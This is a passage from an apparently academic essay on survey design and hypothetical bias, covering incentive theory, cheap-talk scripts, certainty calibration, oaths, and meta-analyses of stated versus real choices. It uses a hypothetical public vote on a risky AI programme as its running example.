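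Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that when a vote can have three or more outcomes, any rule that does not make one person a dictator will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting her preferences. A survey format with more than two possible answers therefore cannot make the truth everyone's best answer, unless the researcher can rule out some preferences people might have. The theorem does not rule out yes-or-no questions that make the truth everyone's best answer, but not every yes-or-no question does so, as the forest fund shows.

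### Extra questions and extra options

Researchers learn little from a single yes or no about how much someone values a programme, so surveys often ask again at a different price, as the Exxon Valdez survey did. The second price suggests to people that the first was not firm. Someone who refused $60 may also refuse $30, hoping for $10. Someone who agreed to $60 may refuse $120 because she now thinks the government could provide the programme for $60. Both refusals lower the estimate, and Carson, Groves and Machina report that researchers usually get lower values when they include the second answer. By this reasoning, the Exxon Valdez median of about $30 is more likely to be too low than too high.

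Offering more options creates a different problem. Suppose a survey lets people choose between fast AI development with a 1% risk of extinction, slow development with a 0.1% risk, and a ban. A woman who wants a ban but expects hardly anyone else to choose it should pick slow development, because that gives her the best chance of stopping the fast version. Voters in three-way elections often face the same choice. The survey would count her as a supporter of slow development. She would have no reason to pick it over a ban if she had no idea what other people would choose, but anyone who has read about earlier polls will have some idea.

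The NOAA panel wanted surveys to remind people of the alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. A respondent who hears about a slower programme may conclude that it is available and reject the fast one for that reason. A researcher would have to mention the slower programme while convincing people that the government will not adopt it if they reject the fast one.

A series of yes or no questions can preserve the incentive to answer truthfully if each answer affects the chance of only one policy. Vossler and colleagues call this independence and warn that researchers cannot assume it holds in an advisory survey. Carson, Groves and Machina use air pollution to show why. Everyone in a city breathes the same air, so officials who ask about several pollution levels must combine the answers to choose one level. Questions about extinction risk raise the same problem because everyone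 would face the same risk. Researchers could avoid it by asking each person about only one level of risk and varying that level between people, but they would need a large sample.

### The highest acceptable risk

"What is the highest risk you would accept?" looks more efficient, because it asks directly for each person's limit. Suppose a government does not yet know how dangerous the AI programme will be. It asks 100 people for their limits and promises to go ahead only if the engineers' final estimate of the risk is below the average answer. Ninety-five people have a true limit of 1%, and five have a true limit of 20%. If everyone answered honestly, the average would be 1.95%.

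Suppose a man's limit is 1% and he expects the average to be 5%. He would like the government's cap to be exactly 1%, because a lower cap might stop the programme at a risk he would accept, and a higher one might let it through at a risk he would not. If the other 99 answers average 5%, he would have to answer minus 395% to bring the overall average down to 1%. He should therefore answer 0%, the lowest answer he can give.

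The five people with a limit of 20% want to raise the average, so they should say 100%. If everyone reasons this way, the survey collects ninety-five answers of 0% and five of 100%. The average is then 5%, as the man expected, and nobody can get a result they prefer by changing their answer. The government would adopt a cap five times the limit of almost everyone it asked.

A government could remove this incentive by setting the cap at the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. Suppose the median is 5%. If the man who says 1% says 0% instead, he is still in the lower half, so the median does not move. He could move it only by answering above 5%, and that could only push the cap further from the one he wants. Similarly, someone whose limit is above the median could move it only by answering below 5%, which could only push the cap further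 from that limit. Nobody gains by lying, and if the same 100 people answer honestly, the cap is 1%.

This works when preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one favourite cap and likes other caps less the further they are from it on either side. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that people with such preferences have no reason to misreport them under the median and a family of related rules. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes people may have any preferences at all. *Theoretical incentive properties of contingent valuation questions* (Schläpfer and Bräuer, 2007), which is about surveys on money, cites a similar result by Pere Riera for open-ended questions.

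Some people's preferences about AI may not be single-peaked. Someone might want either a complete ban or development at full speed, because they think a cautious national programme would let a rival country win. The median rule would not always give them a reason to be honest. The incentive to answer honestly also depends on uncertainty about the programme's danger. If everyone knew that the risk was 3%, someone with a limit of 1% could answer anything from 0% to 2.9% with the same effect.

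### Careless and expressive answers

Few people will spend ten minutes thinking about extinction for a gain of 5 cents. The formula identifies the better answer, but it does not show that respondents will make the effort to find it. In the 2004 draft, Carson and colleagues suggest that people may try less hard as their influence shrinks and that their answers may become more random.

Random answers can still distort the result of a yes or no question by pulling it towards 50%. If 20% of people favour a programme and a quarter of the sample answer by tossing a coin, the result will be 27.5% in favour. The distortion is worse for extreme risks. If only 4% would accept a 10% chance of extinction, the same share of random answers would raise the result to 15.5%.

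A voter in a national referendum also has very little influence, yet Carson and Groves point out that polls taken shortly before a vote usually predict the result well. This suggests that people do not answer at random just because their influence is tiny. But respondents to a survey about AI may have only a minute to consider the arguments, far less than the weeks voters have during a campaign.

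Low stakes also leave room for other motives. The Total Value Team adds a term E for the satisfaction a person gets from saying yes, so that she says yes if

e(V − C) + E > 0

The neighbour who would lose 4 cents by voting for the AI programme will still vote for it if supporting scientific progress gives her 10 cents' worth of satisfaction. Critics of surveys think e is so close to zero that E decides almost every answer. The team replies that answers would then hardly respond to a programme's cost or size, whereas in good surveys they do respond.

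The team acknowledges that this reply depends on E being separate from the programme's costs and benefits. In a survey about AI, the two could easily be connected. Someone might feel prudent rejecting a 10% risk and open-minded accepting a 0.1% risk, and so pass a scope test without ever comparing the risk with the extra income.

People may also care about the decision itself, whatever its consequences. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, call such motives deontological. A woman who believes it is wrong to vote for a gamble with humanity's existence may say no even if she is almost certain that her vote will not count. A working-paper version proposes detecting these motives by changing the probability that a decision has consequences. If people care only about the outcome, lowering the probability should not change their answers as long as it stays above zero.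 If they also care about the decision itself, some of them should switch.

### Whether people reason strategically

Few respondents would say that they think this way. Carson, Groves and Machina reply that people do not need to spell out such judgements, just as they do not for most decisions. With a well-designed yes or no question, it may not matter whether respondents think strategically, because honest and strategic respondents will give the same answer.

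A majority rule and a rule based on combined amounts would give different answers when a survey asks for an amount. Schläpfer and Bräuer asked visitors to nature areas in Germany and Switzerland what they would pay to bring back otters. They told some visitors that the survey would establish whether a majority approved, and others that it would compare everyone's combined willingness to pay with the cost. This made no detectable difference to the amounts people named or to their beliefs about how the answers would be used. If people ignore such information, a median rule will not make them more honest about acceptable AI risk. It may also mean that few of them are answering 0% to pull down an average.

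People who do think strategically may answer a yes or no question untruthfully. Arrow and colleagues recommended this format, arguing that someone unwilling to pay the stated price has no reason to say yes. Schläpfer and Bräuer call this argument a mistake, because whether people have a reason to say yes depends on how they think the government will decide. Suppose a man values a programme at $80 and a survey asks whether he would pay $100. If he thinks analysts will use the answers to estimate the programme's average value, and that his actual bill will be $20, he should say yes. A survey that varied the stated AI risk between people would have the same weakness. Someone asked about a 5% risk might say yes because he thinks the real risk is 0.1% and wants the programme to go ahead.

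Because researchers cannot observe these beliefs directly, the theory's defenders can often explain away a result that seems to contradict it. In one experiment, people in Georgia voted on paying for booklets to warn poor people in New Mexico about toxic hazards, and they voted yes more often when no money was involved. Carson, Groves and Machina suggest that participants may have taken the hypothetical vote as a sign that someone was planning to raise money for the booklets. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. An experiment could clearly contradict one of the theory's predictions, that the share of yes votes stays the same at every probability above zero that the vote is binding.

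Even if that prediction holds, people need a value for V − C before they can report it. Vossler and colleagues explicitly assume that respondents can assign a utility to each policy and to the status quo. Slovic and Fischhoff doubt that people can do this for unfamiliar choices until a question makes them construct a preference. Carson and Groves reply that any such problem would affect purchases and real votes as much as surveys.

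## The view that the bias can be corrected by wording and calibration

The theory of incentives is of little help to a researcher whose survey nobody will act on. Since the 1990s, economists have looked for other ways to get usable answers from such surveys. Some methods change what people read or do before they answer, and others adjust the answers afterwards.

Haghani and colleagues review 56 tests of ten such methods in a second paper on stated choice experiments, which usually ask people to choose between several options instead of voting on one. They conclude that the methods mostly work, though none works everywhere, and recommend that every choice experiment use at least one. The evidence from votes and donations is older and in some ways more informative, because researchers could often hold the real vote as well.

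### Telling people about the bias

A cheap-talk script, read before the question, describes hypothetical bias and asks respondents to answer as if the choice were real. Cummings and Taylor (1999), in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*, made the method widely known among economists. Cummings and Osborne (1996), in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, describe experiments with such scripts at Georgia State University, with more than 70 sessions and about 1,550 votes.

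Participants received $10 for coming and spent up to an hour earning more in trading games. They then voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a particular cause. If more than half voted yes, everyone had to pay, including those who voted no. Other groups heard the same description in the conditional ("we would vote") and knew that nobody would pay.

Some of the groups in the imaginary vote also heard a script that took about five minutes to read aloud. The experimenter told them that 45% of people had voted yes in earlier imaginary votes, compared with 27% in real ones. The experimenter suggested that people who hear about a good cause want to see good things happen, and only think of what they would give up, such as groceries or cinema tickets, when they may have to pay. Finally, the experimenter asked them to vote as they would if the money were really due. The table gives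 the share voting yes.

| What the $10 would fund | Real vote | Imaginary vote | Imaginary vote after the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying natural land in Georgia | 25.3% | 42.6% | 27.0% |
| Guides for households with polluted wells in Albuquerque | 29.7% | 46.4% | 34.5% |
| Protecting rainforest in Costa Rica | 48.9% | 68.3% | 48.5% |
| A walking and cycling trail in Atlanta | 24.5% | 21.6% | not tested |

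For three of the causes, the script removed most or all of the gap. But the groups were small, with only 33 people hearing the rainforest script and 84 hearing the one about wells. For the wells, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −7 to +17 percentage points, which just includes the full original gap. The groups also differed. People who voted for real on the wells were 35 on average and those who heard the script were 22, although Cummings and Osborne report that their results hold in models that allow for such differences. The similar pattern across three causes is more convincing than any single comparison.

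It is less clear why the script worked. Some participants may have taken a hint from the experimenter, who remarked at one point, "I wouldn't throw my money around." Cummings and Osborne tested part of this explanation with a version for the Albuquerque wells that left out the figures of 45% and 27%. Support was 33.9%, almost the same as with the full script, so people were not just aiming for the number they had heard. But the shorter version still told them that people say yes too often in imaginary votes.

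Support for the Atlanta trail was slightly lower in the imaginary vote than in the real one, and Cummings and Osborne could not explain why this cause differed from the others. They did not try the script on it, since there was no bias to remove. A warning against saying yes too easily might have pushed support well below its real level. Craig Broadbent's study of a recreation site, which Haghani and colleagues include in their review, had a similar result. It found no hypothetical bias to begin with, and a script and a certainty question reduced the stated values to less than people actually paid.

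### When scripts fail

*Do explicit warnings eliminate the hypothetical bias in elicitation procedures* (List, 2001) tested the method outside the laboratory, in auctions for sports cards. The warning worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers. *Effects of Cheap Talk on Consumer Willingness-to-Pay for Golden Rice*, by the economist Jayson Lusk, reports a similar divide in a mail survey about a genetically modified rice. The script lowered what most people said they would pay, but had no such effect on those who already knew about the product.

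*A Bayesian Examination of Information and Uncertainty* sets out a theory that fits this pattern. In the theory, respondents are unsure what a good is worth to them, and they use the script as a partly informative signal to revise their estimate. A dealer who knows the price of a card has little reason to revise. Nobody has comparable experience with extinction risk, so a script could strongly affect answers about AI, whether or not the script was correct.

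Short scripts have a mixed record. Aadland and Caplan (2003), in *Willingness to Pay for Curbside Recycling*, found a significant hypothetical bias and reduced it with a short script, but they did not repeat this success in a 2006 study. Haghani and colleagues report that results have depended on the length of the script, how it describes the direction of the bias, and how much people would have to pay.

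Researchers have found other difficulties in choice experiments. Andres Silva and colleagues found that a script helped only people who considered the task easy, and few people would say that about weighing income against extinction. Gregory Howard and colleagues found that the script's effect faded as people made more choices, which is a problem for any survey that asks about several levels of AI risk in a row. In Ryan Bosworth and Laura Taylor's experiment on buying trees, a script led some people to stay out of the market, as they would have done with real money. But it also made participants more sensitive to price than real buyers were, an overcorrection that the number of buyers alone would not reveal.

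### Asking how sure people are

In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks respondents who said yes how sure they are, then recodes unsure yeses as noes. Respondents might give a number on a scale or choose between phrases such as "fairly sure" and "absolutely sure". Researchers recode the unsure answers because someone who would back out when the bill arrived may already have doubts during the survey.

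Patricia Champ and colleagues tried this with donations in 1997. Haghani and colleagues report that hypothetical donations were well above real ones, but the difference was no longer significant when Champ's team counted only the yes answers that people were very certain of. Karen Blumenschein and colleagues had similarly promising results in a field experiment published in 2008. Richard Ready and colleagues studied care for injured wild animals and found that hypothetical values were three times the real ones, and that adjusting for certainty removed most of the difference.

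The weak point of calibration is the choice of cut-off. Suppose 100 people answer the example question about AI and 60 say yes. Those 60 also rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Of them, 25 rate it at 10, 12 at 9, eight at 8, and 15 lower. If the researcher counts only the people who chose 10, support is 25%. With a cut-off of 9 it is 37%, and with a cut-off of 8 it is 45%. If a real referendum would produce 45%, 8 is the right cut-off, but the researcher could learn this only by holding the referendum. A cut-off that worked for questions about donations might not work for questions about extinction risk.

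The usual adjustment is also one-sided, because it turns unsure yeses into noes but leaves unsure noes alone. Suppose 20 of the 40 people who said no also rated their certainty below 8. If the researcher recoded those 20 answers as yes and left the original yeses alone, support would be 80%. If the researcher dropped everyone below 8, it would be 69%. The same 100 answers would then give estimates of support from 25% to 80%, depending on decisions unrelated to what the respondents think of the programme.

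There is some evidence that unsure noes matter. Thijs Dekker and colleagues surveyed people about reducing flood risk and found that unsure respondents opted out more often. Allowing for uncertainty raised the estimated willingness to pay. People who are unsure about an AI programme may also say no because it leaves things as they are. If so, recoding only the unsure yeses would make the error worse.

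Certainty ratings can be unreliable. Ana Bobinac found that they could be significantly correlated with irrelevant information. Doubt can also be reasonable, since someone whose limit is close to 1% faces a near tie in the example and should be unsure of his answer. In a real referendum he would still have to vote one way or the other, and his vote would count as much as anyone else's.

### Oaths and other appeals to honesty

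Some researchers ask participants to swear on their honour to answer truthfully. The method draws on social psychology research suggesting that people try to act consistently with a promise. In 2013 Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues tried it in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. According to Haghani and colleagues, people under oath bid more sincerely in a hypothetical auction than even people bidding for real money. In a later experiment by Jacquemet's team, people who signed an oath were less likely to vote for a public good in a hypothetical referendum.

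The evidence for oaths from choice experiments is weaker. Of the five experiments that Haghani and colleagues list, two found that an oath lowered willingness to pay, and three found no significant change. None compared the answers with real choices, so the three null results could mean either that the oath failed or that there was no bias to remove.

Other researchers have tried to encourage honesty without asking for it directly. In honesty priming, people first complete a small task, such as unscrambling sentences that contain words like "sincere" or "truthful". Tiziana de-Magistris and colleagues found that this brought the values people stated for food into line with those from a treatment with real purchases, whereas a cheap-talk script did not. But in a survey on environmental policy by Howard and colleagues, priming did not significantly change how people responded to price, either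 online or face to face.

For a question about AI, these methods have a clear advantage over cheap talk because they ask respondents to be honest without suggesting which answer is honest. They would help with people who know how they would vote but report something more flattering. They would do little for a woman who sincerely believes she would reject the programme but would change her mind after a month of campaigning in a real referendum, since she could keep her oath and still predict her vote wrongly.

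### Asking what other people would choose

People who inflate their own answers to look good have less reason to do so when they answer for somebody else. Researchers using inferred valuation therefore ask respondents what others would pay and treat the answers as estimates of what the respondents would pay themselves. Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood tested the idea in 2009 on several consumer goods. For goods with a moral appeal, such as organic beef and environmentally friendly dishwashing liquid, people named higher values for themselves than for others, in some cases about twice as high. For goods with little moral appeal, the two values were similar, as one would expect if people were trying to look virtuous.

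Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues compared real donations to environmental projects with people's answers about what they themselves would give and what others would give. Asking about others narrowed the gap, but it remained large. Luisa Menapace and Roberta Raffaelli compared hypothetical choices with actual purchases in a supermarket study, and also found that asking about others reduced the bias without removing it.

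In an AI survey, the method could show which answer people consider respectable. If 40% would accept the programme themselves but expect 60% of others to accept it, saying no may be the answer that makes them look good. If the figures were reversed, saying yes might be. But the gap could also arise because people misjudge each other. Someone who has read alarming stories about AI companies may sincerely think other people are more reckless than they really are. The 60% would then be a mistaken estimate that predicts the public's vote no better than the 40% does.

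The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, combines the two questions and pays people according to their answers. Each person answers yes or no and predicts what share of people will give each answer. People earn more for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. For example, if people predict on average that 50% will accept the AI programme but 60% do, those who said yes score higher for their answer than those who said no.

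The scheme encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A person who accepts the risk will usually expect more people to accept it than a person who rejects it would. She will therefore think the average prediction of acceptance is probably too low, and that "yes" is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. Prelec showed that if everyone else answers honestly, she does best by answering honestly too, even if she knows she is in a minority.

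This gives researchers a way to reward truthful answers about extinction without putting anyone at risk, because the payment depends only on the other answers in the survey. But Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee found that it removed hypothetical bias for just one of the goods they tested, and Menapace and Raffaelli found that it reduced the bias without fully correcting it. The method rewards people for reporting their opinions honestly, but they can honestly report an opinion they formed a minute ago and would not act on.

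### Practice and time to think

Cummings and Osborne also tried to teach people about the bias through experience. A group held an imaginary vote on one cause, then a real vote on the same cause in which people could lose their $10, and then an imaginary vote on a different cause. The researchers hoped that in the last vote participants would remember how it felt to have money at stake.

After practising on the Albuquerque guides, 28.2% voted for land in Georgia, close to the 25.3% in the real vote. After practising on the land, 22.4% voted for the guides, 7 points below the real vote, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Researchers could give people the same practice before a question about AI, because the real vote in the practice is about something else. But participants learn from it that they agree too readily to part with money, which probably would not help them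 decide whether to accept money in return for a risk.

A simpler method is to let people think about the question overnight. When Joseph Cook and colleagues did this in a survey about vaccines, people who had the extra time made fewer inconsistent choices and were willing to pay less. A later study found that willingness to pay dropped by about 40%. Extra time seems especially valuable for a question about extinction, if Slovic and Fischhoff are right that people construct their preferences on the spot.

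Answers given after more thought can be further from what people do. Elizabeth Tilley and colleagues asked people in South Africa how much money they would need to take part in a public hygiene programme, which, like the AI example, is a question about willingness to accept. People who had time to think named lower sums than those who answered immediately. When the researchers checked actual participation, they found that both groups had named too little, and the group with extra time was further off.

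### Dividing by a calibration factor

The most direct correction is to divide people's answers by the ratio of promised to actual payments. If people promise to pay $30 for one good and actually pay $20, a researcher could divide answers about other goods by 1.5. The NOAA panel saw no mechanical correction it could trust, and the votes in Atlanta suggest why.

Support for the land in Georgia was 1.68 times as high in the hypothetical vote as in the real one. The factor was 1.56 for the wells, 1.40 for the rainforest and 0.88 for the trail, although Cummings and Osborne held almost everything else constant, including the price, the voting rule and the general procedure. A researcher who divided the trail's hypothetical support by the land's factor of 1.68 would have predicted real support of about 13%, roughly half the actual figure.

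Subtraction would have worked better for the first three causes, where the gaps were all between 16 and 20 points. But subtracting the average of those gaps from the vote on the trail would have put support below 4%. Applying the factor from the land to the 60% who accept the AI programme would give 36%, while applying the factor from the trail would give 68%. Either figure would look more scientific than the original 60%, but the first implies that most people reject the programme and the second that most accept it.

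Marketing researchers have found a similar dependence on the good. Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, model the price a person states as follows:

stated price = true price + inflation typical of the product category + that person's own deviation

The middle term is usually positive. Hofstetter and colleagues could study it because they worked with ordinary consumer products, for which they could compare hypothetical answers with choices in which people might really have to buy. They report good results for these products, but note that adjustments made after a survey have come close to real payments in some applications and not in others. For AI, a researcher would need to know the middle term for a category in which nobody has ever made a real choice.

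Where data on real choices exist, researchers can estimate a single model from those data and the survey answers. Haghani and colleagues list eleven tests of this approach, on subjects from commuting to tobacco, and count all of them as successes. The real choices supply much of the information that the survey lacks, which makes these results less surprising. Haghani and colleagues acknowledge that data on real choices are usually missing for new goods and for things not sold in a market.

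### What counts as a success

The favourable verdict on these methods depends partly on how researchers have tested them. In the stricter test, they compare the corrected answers with real choices, or at least with choices that involve real money. In the weaker test, they have no real choices to compare with, so they assume they know which way the bias runs and count the method as a success if it moves the answers the other way. The table gives the results for choice experiments in Haghani and colleagues' review, except those that combined a script with a certainty question.

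| Method | Tests without real choices | Tests against real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk alone | 3 of 3 successful | 2 of 5 successful, 3 mixed |
| Certainty follow-up | 1 of 2 successful | 1 of 2 successful, 1 mixed |
| Oath | 2 of 5 successful, 1 mixed | none |
| Asking about others, or truth serum | 2 of 3 successful, 1 mixed | 1 of 2 successful, 1 mixed |
| Time to think | 3 of 3 successful | 0 of 1 successful |

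These numbers are too small to rank the methods, and they exclude the votes in Atlanta. Still, cheap talk and time to think succeeded every time only in studies that did not check them against real choices. Tilley's study would have counted as a success too if she and her colleagues had assumed that people ask for too much compensation and had never looked at who took part. Any test of these methods on the AI example would have the same weakness, because there is no real vote for comparison.

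### A script for the AI question

A cheap-talk script for the example question could follow the one from Atlanta quite closely:

> Your answer will not decide whether the programme goes ahead. People often vote differently when a vote is imaginary than when it counts. In votes on AI programmes like this one, people say ____ more often when the vote is imaginary. We think this is because they can show what they care about without having to live with the result. Please vote as you would if the programme would start tomorrow should a majority vote for it. Think about what you would do with an income 50% higher, and about the 1% chance that you, your family and everyone else would die.

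The researcher has to fill the blank with "yes" or "no" but has no evidence for either. Cummings and Osborne could give people the figures of 45% and 27% because they had held both hypothetical and binding votes. No country has held a binding vote on a programme like the one in the example, so the completed sentence would be untrue with either word.

The charity votes in Atlanta don't establish that people would also say yes too often to the AI programme. A yes in Atlanta meant giving up $10, and the experimenter could explain the bias by pointing out that people forget their other expenses, whereas a yes to the AI programme brings people money. One could just as easily argue that people would say no too often, because in a survey they can refuse to gamble with humanity without giving up any real money, and the extra income would be more tempting if it were real.

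The researcher could delete the sentence and ask people only to vote as if the result counted. The script would then be honest, but it would no longer tell people what to correct. The shortened script in Atlanta left out the figures but kept the direction of the bias, so its success doesn't show that a script without the direction would work. The two closing sentences would also need care, because a vivid description of the deaths and a general description of the income would probably lead more people to say no, while describing what the income could do for a sick parent might have the opposite effect.

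Researchers could at least measure how much the missing word matters by randomly assigning people to different versions. Suppose support is 60% with no script, 48% after a warning that people say yes too often, and 70% after a warning that they say no too often. Changing one word would then have moved support by 22 points and reversed the majority, but the researchers would still not know which of the three figures was closest to a real vote. They would also have to tell two of the groups about a finding that does not exist.

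## How large the gap between stated and real choices is, and which way it runs

The votes in Atlanta suggested that no single correction factor fits every cause, but they covered only four causes. Economists have compared hypothetical and real choices since Peter Bohm's 1972 experiment, and several teams have pooled the results. Correcting survey answers requires a fairly regular gap, and sceptics expect it to be erratic. Incentive theory makes no prediction about questions without consequences, so it is compatible with a gap of any size in either direction.

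### How much people overstate what they would pay

Researchers usually express the gap as the ratio of promised to actual payments, so a ratio of 3 means that people who promise $30 pay $10.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found an average ratio of hypothetical to actual values of about 3. Little and Berrens (2004) found 3.13. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found an average close to 2, according to an Ohio State University press release, Crane (2018), *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) found only 1.2. The reviews covered much the same kind of evidence, but the highest average is more than two and a half times the lowest.

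The averages differ partly because a few extreme results strongly affect them. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, kept only studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments, so that a difference in method could not be mistaken for bias. This left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. The ten largest ratios averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

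If respondents promise $20, a researcher would therefore predict a real payment of about $15 using the median ratio and less than $8 using the mean. In the published version, Murphy and colleagues say that they could find no pattern in the large ratios and that it would be premature to dismiss them as outliers. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, criticizes some researchers for removing extreme results arbitrarily. Most surveys about paying for something may be only mildly biased, but nobody can tell beforehand whether a new one will be an exception.

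The best predictor that Murphy and colleagues found was the stated amount itself. They fitted this equation, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

ln(real payment) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated payment) + 0.046 × [ln(stated payment)]²

Under the paper's equation, someone who promises $10 would pay about $4.90, and someone who promises $100 would pay about $32, so the ratio of stated to actual payment rises from about 2 to 3. The paper's discussion gives lower ratios for small sums than the equation does, so the exact figures are not very dependable. Some of the rise may also be an artefact, because the stated amount is the ratio's numerator and any random error that inflates it also inflates the ratio.

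The equation can't be extended to questions about extinction. The largest stated payment in the data was $301, whereas Jones calculates that eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. For a stated payment of $100,000, the equation predicts a real payment of roughly $168,000. The bias would change direction only because the squared term dominates at large amounts.

Wuyang Hu, one of the two researchers behind the review of 131 studies, told Crane that he takes even the real payments "with a grain of salt", because they too come from experiments. A classroom fitted out as a shop differs from a real shop, and some participants know they are being watched. Hu thinks the true gap may be larger than his own figure.

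### Fields with no bias, and fields where it reverses

The NOAA panel and most of its critics debated willingness to pay for public goods, but choice experiments cover a wider range of decisions. Haghani and colleagues found 57 studies that compared such experiments with more realistic choices.

| Field | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | Strong evidence of bias in 11 |
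| Health | 10 | No bias, or very little, in 7 |
| Transport | 14 | Significant bias in all but 2 |

The health studies are encouraging for surveys about AI risk, because accepting a vaccine or a medicine also means accepting some risk in return for a benefit. Their benchmarks were also unusually good, since nine of the ten studies compared answers with real decisions, such as whether patients accepted a treatment or which drugs doctors prescribed.

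But all ten studies compared what the same people said and did, and those people may have tried to act consistently with their earlier answers. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter found a larger bias in environmental experiments when different people made the hypothetical and real choices. Patients and doctors also know more about illness than survey respondents know about extinction.

In these health studies, a yes predicted behaviour better than a no did. If answers about AI worked the same way, some of the 40% who reject the example programme in the survey would accept it in a real choice, and fewer of the 60% who accept it would switch to rejecting it. The survey would therefore overstate the public's caution.

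In transport surveys, people often understate the value of their time, which is the opposite of the bias that worried the NOAA panel. David Brownstone and colleagues compared survey answers with what American drivers really paid to avoid rush-hour traffic, and found that the payments implied a much higher value of time than the answers did. A Danish experiment on road pricing found much the same. In a laboratory study by Ondřej Krčál and colleagues, the hypothetical and real choices differed only in whether people actually had to wait, and the value of waiting time in the hypothetical version was 70% of its value in the real one. Other transport studies found that people overstated the value of their time, so the direction of the bias varies even within this field.

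Some answers seem more reliable than others within the same survey. Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder found that people in a hypothetical experiment exaggerated how likely they were to buy a steak at all, but not how much more they would pay for a better one. Frode Alfnes and colleagues found the same with salmon. In an experiment by Richard Ready and colleagues on donations to restore land after wildfires, people chose to give something three times as often when they did not have to pay.

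For AI, this suggests that the 60% who accept the programme may be a poor estimate of actual support. The difference between support at a 0.1% risk and at a 1% risk may be a better estimate of how much more popular a safer programme would be, but a government still would not know whether most people wanted either version.

### Selling a goose permit

The example question asks people to accept a risk in return for income, so evidence about selling is closer to it than evidence about buying. For *Measuring Values of Extramarket Goods*, Bishop and Heberlein (1979) posted cheques for between $1 and $200 to 237 hunters who held 1978 Wisconsin permits to shoot one goose each. The hunters had to send back either the cheque or the permit. Bishop and Heberlein asked another sample to imagine such an offer, and also asked what hunters would pay for a permit.

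| Question | Average value of a permit |
|---|---|
| Real offers to buy the permit from the hunter | $63 |
| Imaginary offers to buy it from the hunter | $101 |
| Imaginary purchase by the hunter | $21 |

The hunters said they would demand much more than they actually accepted. If people treat the AI programme the same way, some who say that 50% more income is not enough for them to accept the risk would take the deal if someone really offered it.

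Bishop and Heberlein concluded that people overstate what they would accept and understate what they would pay. The cheques support the first claim well. The second rests on comparing a hypothetical purchase at $21 with a real sale at $63, and these prices could differ just because buying and selling values differ. Murphy and colleagues excluded the study from their data for this reason, while List and Gallet appear to have counted the ratio of the two prices as a measure of bias.

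Bishop, Heberlein and colleagues (1984), in *Does Contingent Valuation Work?*, compared hypothetical and real values using auctions for deer-hunting permits, in which some hunters actually bought permits. They found clear evidence of hypothetical bias, though not enough to make survey values useless for policy. Murphy and colleagues say the series of hunting-permit studies consistently found higher hypothetical values than real ones, which does not fit the claim that people understate what they would pay.

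List and Gallet's finding that the bias is worse in questions about selling than in questions about buying depends on two ratios, 28.20 and 25.79, from a single study by David Brookshire and Don Coursey. That study used an open-ended question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones. When Murphy and colleagues rechecked the data without those two ratios, the difference between buying and selling was no longer significant.

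Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, analyzed a larger set of 86 comparisons from 21 studies. They too concluded that one study had shaped the field's opinion. Most of the comparisons showed no bias, or less than economists usually find in questions about willingness to pay. They also ran an experiment in which people named the sum they would accept for a container of honey, and found no significant difference between answers when the sale was hypothetical and when it was real.

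The honey result weakens one of the main reasons for distrusting the example question, which is that people ask extravagant prices when the sale is hypothetical. But the result has an obvious explanation. People know roughly what honey costs and can buy another jar, so they have little need to imagine anything. The goose permits were harder to replace, and the gap between hypothetical and real prices was wide for them.

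### Avoiding something unpleasant

A few experiments have used goods that people want to avoid, as they do a risk of extinction, rather than goods they want, such as honey and hunting permits. At the University of Wyoming, researchers held auctions involving a harmless but foul-tasting liquid. Some participants could pay to avoid drinking it, and others named the sum for which they would drink it. According to Bishop and colleagues, the hypothetical demands for compensation were very close to the first demands made with real money, and both were well above what people would pay to avoid the drink. But after several rounds with real money, the demands fell sharply, until they were statistically indistinguishable from what people would pay.

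The hypothetical answers predicted people's first real decisions but not those of people with practice. People would get no practice at deciding about AI risk. If a country votes once on the programme, a survey that predicts first decisions would be good enough to predict the vote, but it could still be a poor guide to what people would think after they had learned what the bargain involved.

Min Jeong Kang and Colin Camerer asked people how much they would pay to avoid eating an unpleasant food. Haghani and colleagues report that participants paid more when they really faced eating it than when they only imagined it. The suggested explanation is the hot-cold empathy gap, the tendency of calm people to underestimate how they will feel and behave when agitated. This could also explain the gap among the drivers, because traffic is harder to bear when you are in it.

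The incentives that Carson and Groves describe do not cause any of this, and an oath would not correct it. If the AI risk is more like the unpleasant food than a jar of honey, surveys would understate how much people want to avoid it, and the real vote would be more cautious than the 60% figure implies.

### Gambles with larger prizes

In a well-known experiment published in 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave participants a list of choices between a safer gamble, whose two prizes were close together, and a riskier one, whose prizes were far apart. The chance of winning the better prize rose down the list, and more cautious people waited longer before switching to the riskier gamble. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes. People playing for real money became more cautious as the prizes grew, while people playing for imaginary money made much the same choices as before.

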